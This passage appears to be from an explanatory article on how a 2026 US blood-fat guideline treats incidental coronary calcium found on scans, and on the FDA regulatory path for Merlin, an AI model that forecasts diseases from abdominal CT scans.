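The 2026 American guideline on blood fats advises doctors to consider incidental calcium when they decide whether to start or strengthen treatment in adults without known artery disease. This applies whether a radiologist or a validated algorithm found the calcium. Guideline Central lists the advice as a class 1 recommendation, the strongest kind, but with evidence from non-randomised studies. According to Guideline Central, for moderate or severe calcium it is reasonable to start a high-intensity statin and aim for an LDL below 70 mg/dL, and for mild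 calcium a moderate dose is reasonable.

The recommendation is strong even though the outcome trials have not finished, because large trials have already shown that statins prevent heart attacks, and calcium is direct evidence of the disease that statins treat. Merlin's forecast is not direct evidence of that disease, because a high score for ischemic heart disease could reflect age, illness or how often the patient sees a doctor rather than calcium. None of these recommendations covers a forecast from the whole scan.

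### Merlin's regulatory status

Merlin appears to have no FDA clearance as of early December 2026. In March, NIH said its developers hoped to use existing precedents to win approval for simpler tasks first. NIH didn't list those tasks, but it gave identifying anatomical features as an example of a simple task and predicting disease years ahead as a complex one. The five-year forecast is therefore unlikely to be the first use to reach patients. Writing radiology reports will also have to wait, because Merlin tends to leave out findings, as NIH noted later that month.

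The maker of a bone density tool can cite a cleared device that does the same thing. The maker of a tool that forecasts six diseases from one abdominal scan probably can't, and might need to use the FDA's De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. In 2025 the FDA did authorise a forecasting tool, Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. But it predicts one disease from a test already used to look for that disease, and doctors have established ways to follow up women at high risk.

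A company could also build a product on Merlin's published weights, and the FDA would then have to judge a device whose maker may not fully know how the underlying model works. MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* describes one proposed solution, a confidential file that a foundation model's developer could voluntarily submit for the agency to consult. For Merlin, the file could include the dates and diagnosis codes behind the five-year labels, which a company would otherwise have to reconstruct or replace with its own records.
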